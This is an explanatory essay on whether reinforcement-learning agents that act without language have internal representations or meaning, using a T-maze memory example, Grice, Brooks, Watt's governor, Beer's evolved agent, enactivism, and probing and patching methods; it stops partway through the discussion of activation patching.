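# Do AI agents that act skilfully without language have representations or anything like meaning?

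## What is being asked about an agent that acts without words?

Reinforcement learning trains artificial agents by trial and error. An agent here is a program that takes in observations of its surroundings, such as a maze, a board game or a workbench with a robot arm, and outputs actions. Some actions bring a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct or needs to describe the task to it in words. Agents trained this way can become very skilful. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether anything inside them stands for the maze, the board or the arm in a way comparable to how a belief or a sentence stands for something.

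### How such an agent works

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes and remembers into its next action. A policy can be a simple lookup table, but in most current agents it is a neural network, which consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighted by the strengths of the connections, and passes on a number called its activation. Activations change with every observation, while the connection strengths, or weights, change much more slowly, and in most agents only during training. Willamette University's teaching page *Long Short-Term Memory* therefore describes the activations as a network's short-term memory and the weights as its long-term memory.

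Many tasks need short-term memory because the current observation leaves out something that matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a rodent or a robot in a maze. A common solution is a recurrent network, in which some of the activations at one step feed back in at the next. Murphy writes the general arrangement as two functions. The first takes the agent's old internal state, its last action and the new observation, and returns a new internal state. The second is the policy, which takes the internal state and returns an action. The agent keeps a state that sums up the past well enough to act on, if training went well, rather than a full record of what has happened to it.

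Engineers also sort agents by whether they contain a world model, a component that predicts how the environment will change when the agent acts. A model-based agent uses these predictions to choose what to do, as a chess program does when it tries out moves on an internal board. A model-free agent has no such separate component. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists the model as an optional part of reinforcement learning and describes it as the agent's "understanding of the environment", a looser use of "understanding" than most philosophers would accept. The term "model-free" can mislead in the other direction, because it describes only how engineers built the agent and doesn't rule out a model forming inside the network during training.

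### The corridor agent

An invented agent starts each trial at one end of a corridor, where a lamp lights up for one step. The lamp is blue when food is behind the left-hand door at the far end, and yellow when it is behind the right-hand door. The lamp then goes out, and the agent walks down a blank corridor in which every step looks the same. It reaches a junction that looks the same on every trial and turns left or right. It gets a reward if it finds the food. The agent is model-free, its policy is a recurrent network, and after training it turns the correct way every time.

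Engineers have built worlds much like this one, usually called T-mazes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, Bakker (2001) put a "road sign" at the start of a corridor to show which way the goal lay. The network received the sign as three digits, 011 or 110, the squares along the corridor as 101, and the junction as 010. The correct turn earned a reward of 4 and the wrong one a penalty of 0.1. Bakker's model-free network contained memory cells, units that can hold a value unchanged for a long time, and learned gates that control when a signal enters a cell and when the stored value passes to the rest of the network. He trained ten networks at each corridor length. All ten learned the task at every length he tried up to 50 steps, and performance declined gradually in longer corridors.

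At the junction the input is 010 wherever the goal is. A policy that used only the current observation would have to treat both cases alike, so it would be correct half the time and average 1.95 a trial instead of 4. We can therefore infer, without examining the network's internals, that a network that turns correctly on every trial must reach the junction in a different internal state after each sign. Bakker points out that the agent has to remember just one bit.

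The agent might keep the bit outside its network. A robot that leans left after one cue and right after the other can read its own posture later. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks for this kind of storage in a robot's pose. The T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) is designed to rule it out, because the player gets its cue in a separate room, waits there, and is only then moved to the middle of the maze. The corridor agent has to keep the bit inside its network because its corridor is one step wide.

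During the walk that bit doesn't affect what the agent does, since it steps forward whichever colour the lamp was. Li and colleagues quantify this point with a task in which a robot arm receives two cues and waits. It then grasps an object on the side given by one cue and places it in the slot given by the other. While the arm waits, its current action depends on neither cue and so requires no memory. But to act correctly later, a policy must carry two bits until the grasp, one bit until the placement and none afterwards. The trained policies that kept the needed information carried very nearly these amounts. In another task the arm handled one of up to 512 hidden masses, and the mass affected how the arm moved but never what it ought to do. During the grasp the memory held at most 0.04 bit about the mass. Li and colleagues trained these policies to imitate an expert and penalised surplus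 memory, so an ordinary reward-trained agent may well keep more unneeded information. Still, the results fairly illustrate the kind of state in question, which depends on something no longer present and matters for a later action.

Let B be the corridor agent's state after a blue lamp. B might merely cause the agent to turn left, as the setting of a railway switch causes a train to go left. It might be a record that the lamp was blue. Or it might be something like a claim that the food is behind the left-hand door. The people who build T-mazes do not agree even on how to describe the cue. Bakker's sign indicates where the goal is. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), the cue indicates which of two hallways the agent is in. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026),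 where the agent passes through a chain of T-junctions and has to overwrite each cue with the next, the cues stand for the instructions "turn left" and "turn right". The network receives none of these descriptions, only a few numbers at the start and a reward at the end.

### Three things that go by the name of meaning

Smoke means fire, a bus conductor's three rings mean that the bus is full, and the word "food" means food. These are different senses of "mean" that are easy to confuse, and B has meaning in the first sense almost automatically.

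In his classic paper *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural from nonnatural meaning. Spots that mean measles have natural meaning, because if the patient did not have measles, the spots never meant it. Three rings on a bus's bell have nonnatural meaning, since they can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and it is not.

B is a natural sign of several things. On every normal trial it occurs with a blue lamp, food on the left and a left turn soon to come, and it carries one bit of information about each. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how different fields use the word "representation" and identifies two shortcomings in the view that representing is just carrying information. First, a state that correlates with many things has no single content. Second, correlation leaves no room for error. The paper's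 example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so measuring that information cannot show that those states misrepresent the location.

Word meaning requires much more. On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes how he then sought to explain a sentence's conventional meaning in terms of what people meant by it on particular occasions. The corridor agent has no audience and no conventions, so if word meaning requires these, B does not mean anything in the way a word does.

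The bus bell can be mistaken, and somebody uses it to communicate. Grice treats these two features together, but a state might have the first without the second. A person who misjudges the depth of a step has got something wrong, though she was not telling anyone anything. The question about wordless agents is whether states like B can be right or wrong in this way and, if so, how close that comes to the meaning of words. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that instruments which display information in conventional symbols blur Grice's line between natural signs and language. But the difference between a state that can be in error and one that cannot is clear enough to work with.

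### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

A representation's vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing. In the corridor agent, if it has representations, the vehicle would be a pattern of activations. The content is what the representation is about, and it determines the conditions under which the representation is correct. A state misrepresents something when it represents it incorrectly.

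The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example. Out of the corner of your eye, you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street as a cat. The vehicle is a state of your brain, and its content is *cat*. Philosophers call the thing the state is aimed at on this occasion, here the paper, the target. Because the paper is not a cat, the state misrepresents it. Misrepresenting something is different from merely failing to correlate with anything. If the corridor were so long that the corridor agent's bit faded, and the network reached the junction in the same state after either colour of lamp, the agent would have lost information. That alone would not make its state wrong about the food.

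Finding the vehicle, the internal state that carries a representation, can take some care. Li and colleagues read the memory of one recurrent network through a simplified code attached to the network, and found only 1.06 of the two bits the task required. The rest was in parts of the network's state that the code did not measure.

Working out what B represents is harder. In normal trials the possible contents of B are either all true or all false, so to tell them apart we need to look at trials where something goes wrong. Each row below describes a trial in which the agent reaches the junction in state B.

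| What happens | B as a record of the lamp | B as a claim about the food | B as an order to turn left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing unusual | correct | correct | carried out |
| Someone moves the food to the right-hand door after the lamp goes out | correct | wrong | carried out |
| The lamp was yellow, but a fault in the network produces B | wrong | wrong | carried out |
| The agent's steering jams | correct | correct | not carried out |

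The content in the middle two columns is descriptive, meaning that it concerns how things are. An order has directive content, which concerns what is to be done, and it can go unfulfilled but cannot be false. The railway-switch view has no column. On that view, B is not about anything, so it is never wrong, even when the agent misses its food.

In each of the first three rows of the table, the agent turns left. Watching it turn will not show which column is right, or whether the agent represents anything at all. Settling those questions requires an account of what a state must do to count as a representation and of what determines its content, and both are contested.

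Part of the trouble is that the two sides of the dispute use the word "representation" in stricter and looser senses. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that in machine learning it usually refers to any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. B is plainly a representation in that loose sense. Philosophers normally use a stricter sense, which is the one at issue here. In that sense, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and guides the system because it stands for that thing. Baker and colleagues use "internal state" as a neutral term for anything that might qualify, so that their choice of words doesn't decide the question.

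### Why language models do not settle it

The corridor example is useful because language models, which can produce fluent sentences about food and doors, are a poor test case for whether an AI system has meaning of its own. As Landau and Keren note, such models learn from internet-scale data, by tasks such as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). People wrote most of that text, and its words had meanings before any model processed them. Suppose a researcher finds a state inside a language model that reliably accompanies sentences about food behind a left-hand door. The state might stand for the food, or it might track how people write about food and get whatever meaning it has from them. Philosophers call aboutness that does not derive from other aboutness "original intentionality", and such a finding would leave it unclear whether the state's aboutness was original or derived.

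The corridor agent has no text from which to get meaning. If B is about the food, that has to come from how training shaped the network and from what the agent does in its corridor. Human purposes still play a part, since people chose the agent's sensors and decided what would earn it reward. Even if B is about the food, that would not by itself show that the agent is conscious of anything, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of content are not usually theories of how anyone consciously grasps a meaning.

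## Can an agent be skilful without representing anything?

Several roboticists and philosophers have argued that a system can steer, catch or avoid things well with no internal state that stands for what it is dealing with. This is a stronger claim than that skill needs no language, and much of their case rests on machines simple enough for anyone to inspect. If they are right, state B might direct the corridor agent without representing anything, as a railway switch directs a train.

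### Brooks's layered robots

In the early 1980s, a typical robot used its sensor readings to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model, and then carried out the plan. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought building the model was a mistake. His 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation" describes robots made of layers, each connecting sensors to motors without a central model. In one robot, the lowest layer used a ring of sonar sensors to move away from anything close. A second layer picked a new random heading every ten seconds or so. A third looked for distant places and steered the robot toward them, overriding the random headings. The lowest layer kept running throughout, so the robot could swerve around a person without any part of it recording that a person was there.

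Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot's stored model of a room goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chair. A robot that senses the room often enough doesn't need a stored model, because the room itself is always up to date and contains every detail. The argument assumes that the robot's sensors can pick up the relevant facts when it needs them.

Critics often took Brooks to reject representation altogether. He called this criticism invalid, in a passage quoted by a historical review that shares his paper's title, *Intelligence without Representation*. He rejected traditional AI's representation schemes, which expected a one-to-one correspondence between objects in the world and items in the machine, and he rejected explicit representations of goals. But he allowed representations that are "partial models of the world". B would be a very partial model, so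 Brooks's robots do little to rule it out.

### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder's example of a device that does its job well without containing any representations is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century.

A steam engine turns a flywheel, which should keep a constant speed even when the load on the engine changes. In a 1995 paper, van Gelder began by imagining how a programmer might solve this problem. A device would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to adjust the steam valve, adjust it and start again. The device would need some symbol for the speed, because the later steps operate on that symbol.

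Watt's governor has no such steps. As Bechtel explains in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), a vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the wheel slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. The obvious candidate in the governor is the angle of the arms, which might stand in for the speed of the engine. He argued that it does not. We should call something a representation only if doing so helps to explain how the system works, he said, and standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. He also thought that angle and speed were related in the wrong way.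 The arms obey roughly this equation:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle of the arms, θ′ is how fast it is changing, and θ″ is how fast that rate is changing. The engine's speed is ω, and the other letters are constants for gearing (n), gravity (g), arm length (l) and friction (r). The speed affects how the angle's motion changes, given the arms' current position and motion, but it does not fix the angle. The angle matches the speed only once both have settled, and until then the angle is also changing the speed through the valve. Van Gelder concluded that angle and speed are coupled too closely for "stands in for" to describe their relation, and that the equations describe it better.

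In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) proposed that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, meaning systems whose states change over time according to laws like the one above. He defended this as an open empirical hypothesis. The governor is only an example of how such a system could do without representations.

Bechtel replied that it doesn't matter whether engineers use the word "representation". Their explanation of the governor works only because the angle of the arms varies with the speed of the flywheel and the valve responds to that angle. He divided the device into three parts that run on different principles: steam pressure turns the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The speed affects the valve only through the arms, so the angle stands in for the speed in controlling the valve. On Bechtel's account,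 a state is a representation if another process uses it in this way. The arms lag after a sudden change of load, but this need not count against his account, because a state that has a function can fail to perform it. We could say that the angle briefly misrepresents the speed.

Tonneau suggests that the two philosophers most likely disagreed because they conceived of representation differently. This seems right, and neither conception settles the question about trained agents. On Bechtel's, B would readily count as a representation, since at the junction the agent has access to the lamp only through B. But the float in a toilet cistern would count too, since it stands in for the water level in controlling the inlet valve. If a cistern has representations in this sense, then we learn little about whether a trained agent has anything like meaning by finding that it has them too. Van Gelder's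 test is stricter but depends heavily on judgement, because people can disagree about when it helps to explain something by saying that one thing stands in for another. The philosopher William Ramsey made the general demand that we say what it is for a state "to play a representational role in a physical system", as Ward (2026) puts it in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*.

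### An agent that catches circles

A governor regulates one quantity and doesn't have to distinguish between things. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer examined a simulated agent that sorts objects into two categories, a task closer to what psychologists mean by cognition.

The agent slides left and right while an object falls towards it. It should catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its "eye" consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray feeds a sensory neuron with a signal that grows stronger as the object gets closer. The sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which also connect to one another, and these drive two motor neurons. As in the governor, an input changes how fast a neuron's state is moving rather than setting the state directly:

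τ × (rate of change of s) = −s + weighted input

Here s is the neuron's state, and τ determines how slowly it responds. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning. The algorithm makes random variations on a population of networks and keeps those that score well. The score depended on how close the agent ended up to the circles and how far from the diamonds. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

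This agent first centres the object in its view and then moves back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, these sweeps shrink until the agent sits underneath, but if it is a diamond, the agent makes a large move away. Beer found that the agent relies mainly on width. The circle was 30 units wide and the diamond about 42, and the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 for a variety of shapes.

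To find out when the agent decides, Beer swapped the circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. The outcome went back and forth between depending on the swap and not depending on it, and became stable only when the movement was nearly complete. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to say that the agent decides before it acts.

He then treated the agent and the falling object as one system with 16 variables: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Each trial traces a path through the possible states of this system. The paths form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for objects that start on the right, and the bundles wind around each other as the object falls. With a circle, the bundles collide at the midline and the agent catches it. A wider object unwinds the bundles,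 so they miss each other at the midline and the agent moves away. The agent tended to catch certain shapes that were nearly diamonds by mistake, because for these shapes the bundles collided at an earlier crossing. He also used the analysis to predict correctly that disabling one connection at a crucial moment would make the agent avoid circles.

Beer found no neurons that detected circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of interneuron activity represented width. The interneurons were active at many points in both circle and diamond trials. When he held the object still instead of letting it fall, the agent centred the diamond and avoided the circle at very close range, the opposite of what it was evolved to do. Beer argues that the difference between the two shapes emerges only as network, body and falling object interact, and that the network by itself does not "know" it.

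This is better evidence than the governor, because people would naturally describe the agent's behaviour in terms of concepts and decisions, and Beer looked for their counterparts inside it. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a feature from a network's activations, might still recover the object's width from the five interneurons. That would be unsurprising, since the agent's behaviour depends on width, and it would not show that the network uses the activity to stand for width. The evidence comes from one agent with 14 neurons, though, and Beer notes that nobody had yet studied how far the result generalises to other agents evolved on the same task.

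### Skilled coping and minds without content

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI for decades, started from human expertise. A learner driver follows rules about when to change gear, whereas an experienced driver responds to the situation without consulting rules. In a 2002 paper drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus argued that we store skills as dispositions to respond to situations, not as representations in the mind. A tennis player senses that a stroke is going slightly wrong and adjusts without having to picture the right one. Dreyfus thought that simulated neural networks worked similarly, because past experience changes their connections and therefore their responses to new input.

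This is a good description of much of what a trained policy does, but a weaker argument about what is inside the policy. Experts can report what they notice when they act, but their brains may well contain representations that they never notice. The account also fits the corridor agent's walk better than its turn, because nothing in the scene at the junction calls for going left rather than right.

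Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend radical enactivism, the view that basic forms of perception and action involve no content. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, quote Hutto and Myin's example of a person chasing and grasping a swirling leaf. Hutto and Myin say the person's actions are directed towards the leaf "yet without representing" it. They mainly argue that correlation, like that of smoke with fire, is not content, and that evolution does not turn it into content. Evolution can give a frog a response aimed at flies without giving the frog a claim about flies that might be mistaken. In their view, content arises only with social practices, such as language, in which people hold one another to standards of correctness.

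If Hutto and Myin are right, B has no content, no matter what we find inside the network, because the corridor agent has no social practices. Experiments on the agent can't refute this view, and Beer's findings don't establish it. Whether it is right depends on whether selection or training can set a standard by which an internal state is correct or mistaken. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends on what a state was selected or trained to do, and its defenders say that selection or training can set such a standard.

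### When the relevant thing is absent

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio thought the opponents of representation had chosen convenient examples. Watt's governor never loses contact with the flywheel, and Brooks's robots can sense the obstacles they avoid. Clark and Toribio called two other kinds of problem "representation-hungry". In one, the agent has to deal with something absent, non-existent or merely possible. In the other, it has to respond to things that share no simple physical feature, as when someone picks out all the valuable objects in a room.

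The corridor agent's problem is representation-hungry because what the agent needs to respond to is absent. When it turns, the lamp is out and the food is behind a door. The agent can't use the world as its own model here, since what it can sense is the same on every trial. The task isn't especially abstract, as the lamps differ in colour, one blue and the other yellow.

*Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* tested simulated agents on a sorting task in which identical inputs sometimes called for different responses, and found that agents could cope with or without internal memory. An agent that can move around freely has some control over what it senses next. The corridor agent lacks that freedom, so it has to store its bit internally.

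Beer accepts that there is "some truth" in the objection as applied to his own agent, which always has the object in view. For harder cases, he replies that a system needs only an internal state that depends on its past in order to respond differently to the same input. Physical systems in general have internal states, and few people would call all of those states representations. His research programme went on to tasks in which the relevant object does disappear. *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, an outline of a talk, lists short-term memory among the behaviours of its evolved agents.

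Beer's reply is correct but limited. Suppose a signalman sets a railway switch in the morning and goes home, and in the afternoon the switch sends a train to the left. Its position stores one bit of information about something absent and guides the train, yet we can explain all of this without saying that the switch represents anything. So the corridor task shows that the agent needs an internal state that depends on the lamp and controls the turn, but not that this state is a representation in the strict sense. The task does rule out explaining the turn as a response to the present scene, which is the kind of explanation Brooks relied on.

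### Does reinforcement learning involve representations by definition?

Rusanen and colleagues think the critics have too narrow an idea of what representations are for. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to find actions that bring reward, and an accurate description of the world matters only as far as it helps with that. The narrower idea, that a representation must describe present surroundings, is easy to get from examples philosophers have long discussed, such as the cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark moving dots.

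A reinforcement-learning system estimates the value of each state in order to maximise its long-term reward. A state's value is the expected total reward from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. A planning system also has a world model, which Rusanen and colleagues call a forward model. The system then picks the action that leads, on average, to the next state with the highest value. Rusanen and colleagues argue that because predicted states do not exist yet, no present stimulus can account for how the system deals with them. They conclude that value estimates and forward models are "goal-directed representations", which stand in for the expected results of action.

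This describes an algorithm, and an agent need not represent the quantities used to describe the algorithm that produced it. Physicists can predict the shape of a soap film by calculating which surface has the smallest area, but nothing in the film represents area. Similarly, in some reinforcement learning methods, engineers let the policy act, see how much reward it gets, and strengthen the tendencies that led to good results. Expected reward appears in the mathematics that explains why this works, but the network may output only the probability of each action. Other methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate value. After training, engineers can often delete the critic without changing the agent's behaviour.

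The argument is stronger for model-based agents, whose forward model is a working part that they need in order to plan. But Dewhurst argues that the parts of a computing mechanism function purely through their physical interactions, and that a representational interpretation of them is optional. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2021) makes the same case about reinforcement learning, but claims only that the approach "can be given" such an interpretation.

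Another problem is what these representations would be about. Rusanen and colleagues say that a forward model represents the algorithm's "synthetic environment", the set of states that its designers specified. They deny that the model therefore represents the physical world, even if the synthetic environment does. On this view, the forward model of a robot that grasps leaves is not about leaves. Showing that B is about food would require a different argument.

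They do refute the idea that every representation must be a report on present surroundings. An estimate of what an action will bring is also more plausibly capable of error than a mere correlation. If a network in Bakker's maze estimates that a turn will bring 4, the reward for a correct turn, but the turn brings −0.1, the estimate is off by 4.1. Whether this is misrepresentation depends on whether the estimate stands for future reward.

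A result about time shows how far the description of an algorithm can differ from what an agent represents. On a common view, being rational about the future means maximising total expected utility over time, with later utility counting for less. Brown (2023), in *Inter‐temporal rationality without temporal representation*, analyses reinforcement-learning algorithms and argues that an agent could be rational in this way, and so sensitive to time, without representing temporal facts such as how long something lasts or what comes before what.

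A small calculation, not taken from Brown, illustrates how this could work. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. A reward of 4 is worth 4 if it comes on the next step, 3.6 if it comes a step later and 3.24 a step after that. During training, the algorithm moves the value of each state towards the reward that follows plus 0.9 times the value of the next state. It compares only neighbouring states, so it never has to count the steps to the food. The resulting agent will prefer a short corridor to a long one with the same food at the end. Yet a value of 3.24 does not specify a delay, since an immediate reward of 3.24 would have the same value. So although the mathematical definition of what the agent maximises includes time, nothing in the agent needs to represent it.

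Brown's conclusion depends on a demanding notion of what counts as representing time. It also concerns only time, so an agent that doesn't represent delays might still represent food or doors. But the conclusion extends the case against representation to a skill that seems to require thinking about the future.

### Which skills does the case cover?

The case for skill without representation is strongest when the agent keeps sensing what it needs to respond to, as in steering, keeping a steady speed, avoiding obstacles and catching a falling object. An agent can do these tasks well without an internal stand-in for the thing it is dealing with. It may still have representations, because evolution or training may produce them even where they are not necessary, so we have to look inside each agent to find out.

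Tasks with a delay, like the corridor agent's, require an internal state that carries information about something absent. The machines discussed here don't settle whether such a state represents anything, because a switch could do the same job. The case for skill without representation is weakest for skills that put the same information to different uses. Suppose the corridor agent sometimes entered the junction from the opposite side, so that food behind the same door now called for a right turn. The agent would fail if its state merely triggered a left turn, but would succeed if the state correlated with the food's location and the network combined it with the agent's direction of travel. Brooks's robots, Watt's governor and Beer's agent don't show that an agent could handle many such changes without something like a map, and some theorists have tried to prove that a broadly competent agent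 must encode a model of its world.

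## What must an internal state do to count as a representation, and how is that tested?

The railway switch and the corridor agent's state B each store one bit, and each determines which way something goes. Anyone who thinks B represents something and the switch does not has to explain the difference. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. Every state inside a machine has causes and effects, and an engineer can describe them without mentioning representation. To meet the challenge, we have to say what a state does by standing for something that it would not do simply as a cause. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", because people call almost anything between a neural network's input and output a representation.

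Trained networks are unusually well suited to testing answers to the challenge. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that researchers can record any activation in a network and change it at will, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Carrying information, being usable and being used

Baker and colleagues sort the scientific uses of "representation" into three levels, according to how much each asks of a state.

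At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A person's heart rate represents how excited she is, and because correlation is symmetric, causes also represent their effects. B counts as a representation at this level, but so does the position of the railway switch. Engineers find this level useful for comparing ways of encoding data, but it doesn't help meet Ramsey's challenge.

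Level 2 adds that the information must be relevant to the agent's goals, or in a format that the rest of the system could use, or both. A rat looking for food in a maze usually has no use for the texture of the walls, however well its brain registers it. The retina's signals contain the information that the object in view is a cat, but in a format that takes the brain several more stages of processing to decode. Whether a format is usable depends on the user, just as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key.

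At Level 3, the system must use the state. Baker and colleagues describe a person judging which way a field of moving dots is drifting overall. Many parts of her nervous system carry information about the direction of individual dots that might help her judge, but only the states that affect her judgement are representations at Level 3. A state need not affect behaviour straight away, because it can also count by influencing another part of the system, such as memory.

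Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since different research projects need different ones. Level 3 is the most relevant to whether a wordless agent has anything like meaning, because a representation in the strict sense has to guide the system. But guiding a system isn't sufficient, since a railway switch guides a train without representing anything. A state's causal role may also leave its content open. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and drives the frog to snap at prey, but people still argue about what that region represents.

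### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

In a 2023 paper on language-processing networks, Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The third condition is meant to separate representation from correlation. Smoke, for example, correlates with fire but cannot misrepresent it.

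Yetman accepts versions of the first two conditions and drops the third. For him, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. He claims these conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

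Yetman argues against the third condition, which requires that a representation could be wrong. The condition is motivated by the idea that correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, but he thinks neither explains anything alone. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if she holds it upside down. A driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine if she stays on them. In a footnote, he adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, so the condition would absurdly exclude it.

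Yetman is right that success depends on both a map's accuracy and how an agent uses it. But Harding's condition requires only that a state could be wrong, and it can hold even if no simple rule connects wrong states with failed actions. The second Toronto example depends on the possibility of error, because calling the side streets wrong means saying that the map misrepresents them. The point about knowledge isn't strong either, because someone who knows that a shop is open has a belief that would have been false if the shop had closed early.

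Dropping the condition also means that some odd cases count as representations. The float in a toilet cistern seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions, since the cistern refills to the same level under a range of disturbances. Harding's third condition might not exclude the float, since a plumber could say that a stuck float gives a false reading, but to apply that condition we have to ask what standard the float falls short of.

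That standard is hard to find by examining the state itself. Suppose a fault in the corridor agent sometimes produces B after a yellow lamp. We could say that B stands for a blue lamp and is occasionally wrong, or that it stands for "a blue lamp, or a yellow lamp and a fault" and is never wrong. Geiger and colleagues discuss the same choice for a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception would describe the network perfectly. They suggest that we might still prefer the simple one because it predicts more, or because a larger system containing the network treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

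So Harding's third condition belongs in an account of representation, but it needs a different kind of test from the other two. Researchers test for information with a probe and for use by changing the network's activations. To test for misrepresentation, they must first propose what the state stands for and then examine the agent's mistakes. If they propose that B stands for a blue lamp, misrepresentation would explain why the corridor agent wrongly turns left after a yellow lamp when its network is in B.

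### Reading a state with a probe

To probe the corridor agent, a researcher runs it on several hundred trials, records its activations at the junction and labels each recording "blue" or "yellow". A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights and c is a constant. A positive score counts as "blue" and a negative one as "yellow". The weights start random, and training adjusts them after each error until the error rate stops falling. The researcher then tests the probe on trials she kept out of training. If it classifies the lamp's colour correctly much more often than chance, the activations carry information about the lamp.

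The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the answer itself. A complicated enough decoder, for example, could identify an object from activity in the retina. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is also the first thing each unit in the network does, so the rest of the network could probably read anything that the probe can. Yetman compares this to a treasure hunt in which an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can. If a linear probe fails, though, the information may still be there in another form.

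Even a successful linear probe needs to be compared with baselines, one of which is the same probe trained on the raw input. An agent that sees a whole maze from above receives the position of every wall at every step, so a probe that finds the walls in its activations may only be recovering the input image. The test is how much better the probe does on the activations than on the image. For the corridor agent, a probe trained on the input at the junction can do no better than chance, because that input is always the same.

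The second baseline is an untrained network of the same design. A unit with random connections might happen to keep 0.9 of its value from one step to the next. If a blue lamp sets it to 1 and a yellow lamp sets it to −1, its value after 20 steps is about 0.12 or −0.12. In a network without noise, a probe will read the lamp's colour from this unit perfectly, although the network has learned nothing and may turn the same way on every trial. Only what a probe finds beyond this baseline can be attributed to training. Researchers can also check the probe itself with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which use arbitrary labels. A probe that does well on these is memorising examples, so its success on the real labels is weaker evidence about the network.

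Baselines can't separate two features that occur together. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a brain response that seems to track whether an apple is ripe. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red, the response may be tracking colour. Researchers can test this by using a variety that can be ripe while green and checking whether the response still varies with ripeness among the green apples. Yetman describes a real case, in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes did well until the researchers tested them on negated versions of the statements. Some then did worse than chance, so they had probably picked up a feature that merely accompanied truth in the training examples.

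On normal trials in the corridor, probes for the lamp's colour, the food's location and the coming turn would all have the same labels, so they would be the same probe. Moving the food after the lamp goes out would separate the first two, but it would not settle what B is about, because a state that still tracked the lamp could be about the food's location and be wrong.

### Changing a state to see what it does

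Suppose one unit in the corridor agent receives a copy of the stored bit but has no outgoing connections. A probe can read the lamp's colour from it perfectly, but the unit cannot affect what the agent does. Pohl and colleagues conclude that no measure of information can show that a system uses a state, because use is causal. They also conclude that the best evidence comes from changing the state directly while keeping the stimulus and the task the same.

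In patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another. For example, they run the corridor agent after a blue lamp and save its activations at the tenth step. Then they run it after a yellow lamp, put in the saved activations at the tenth step and let it continue. If it turns left, something they copied controls the turn. Copying the whole internal state would prove little, because the rest of the corridor looks the same on every trial, so a network without randomness would have to continue as it did after the blue lamp. Researchers learn more by copying only a few units, or a single direction in the space of activations, such as the one that a probe found. As a control, they can patch in the same units from another yellow-lamp trial, which should change nothing. They can also patch an equally large part of the network chosen at random.

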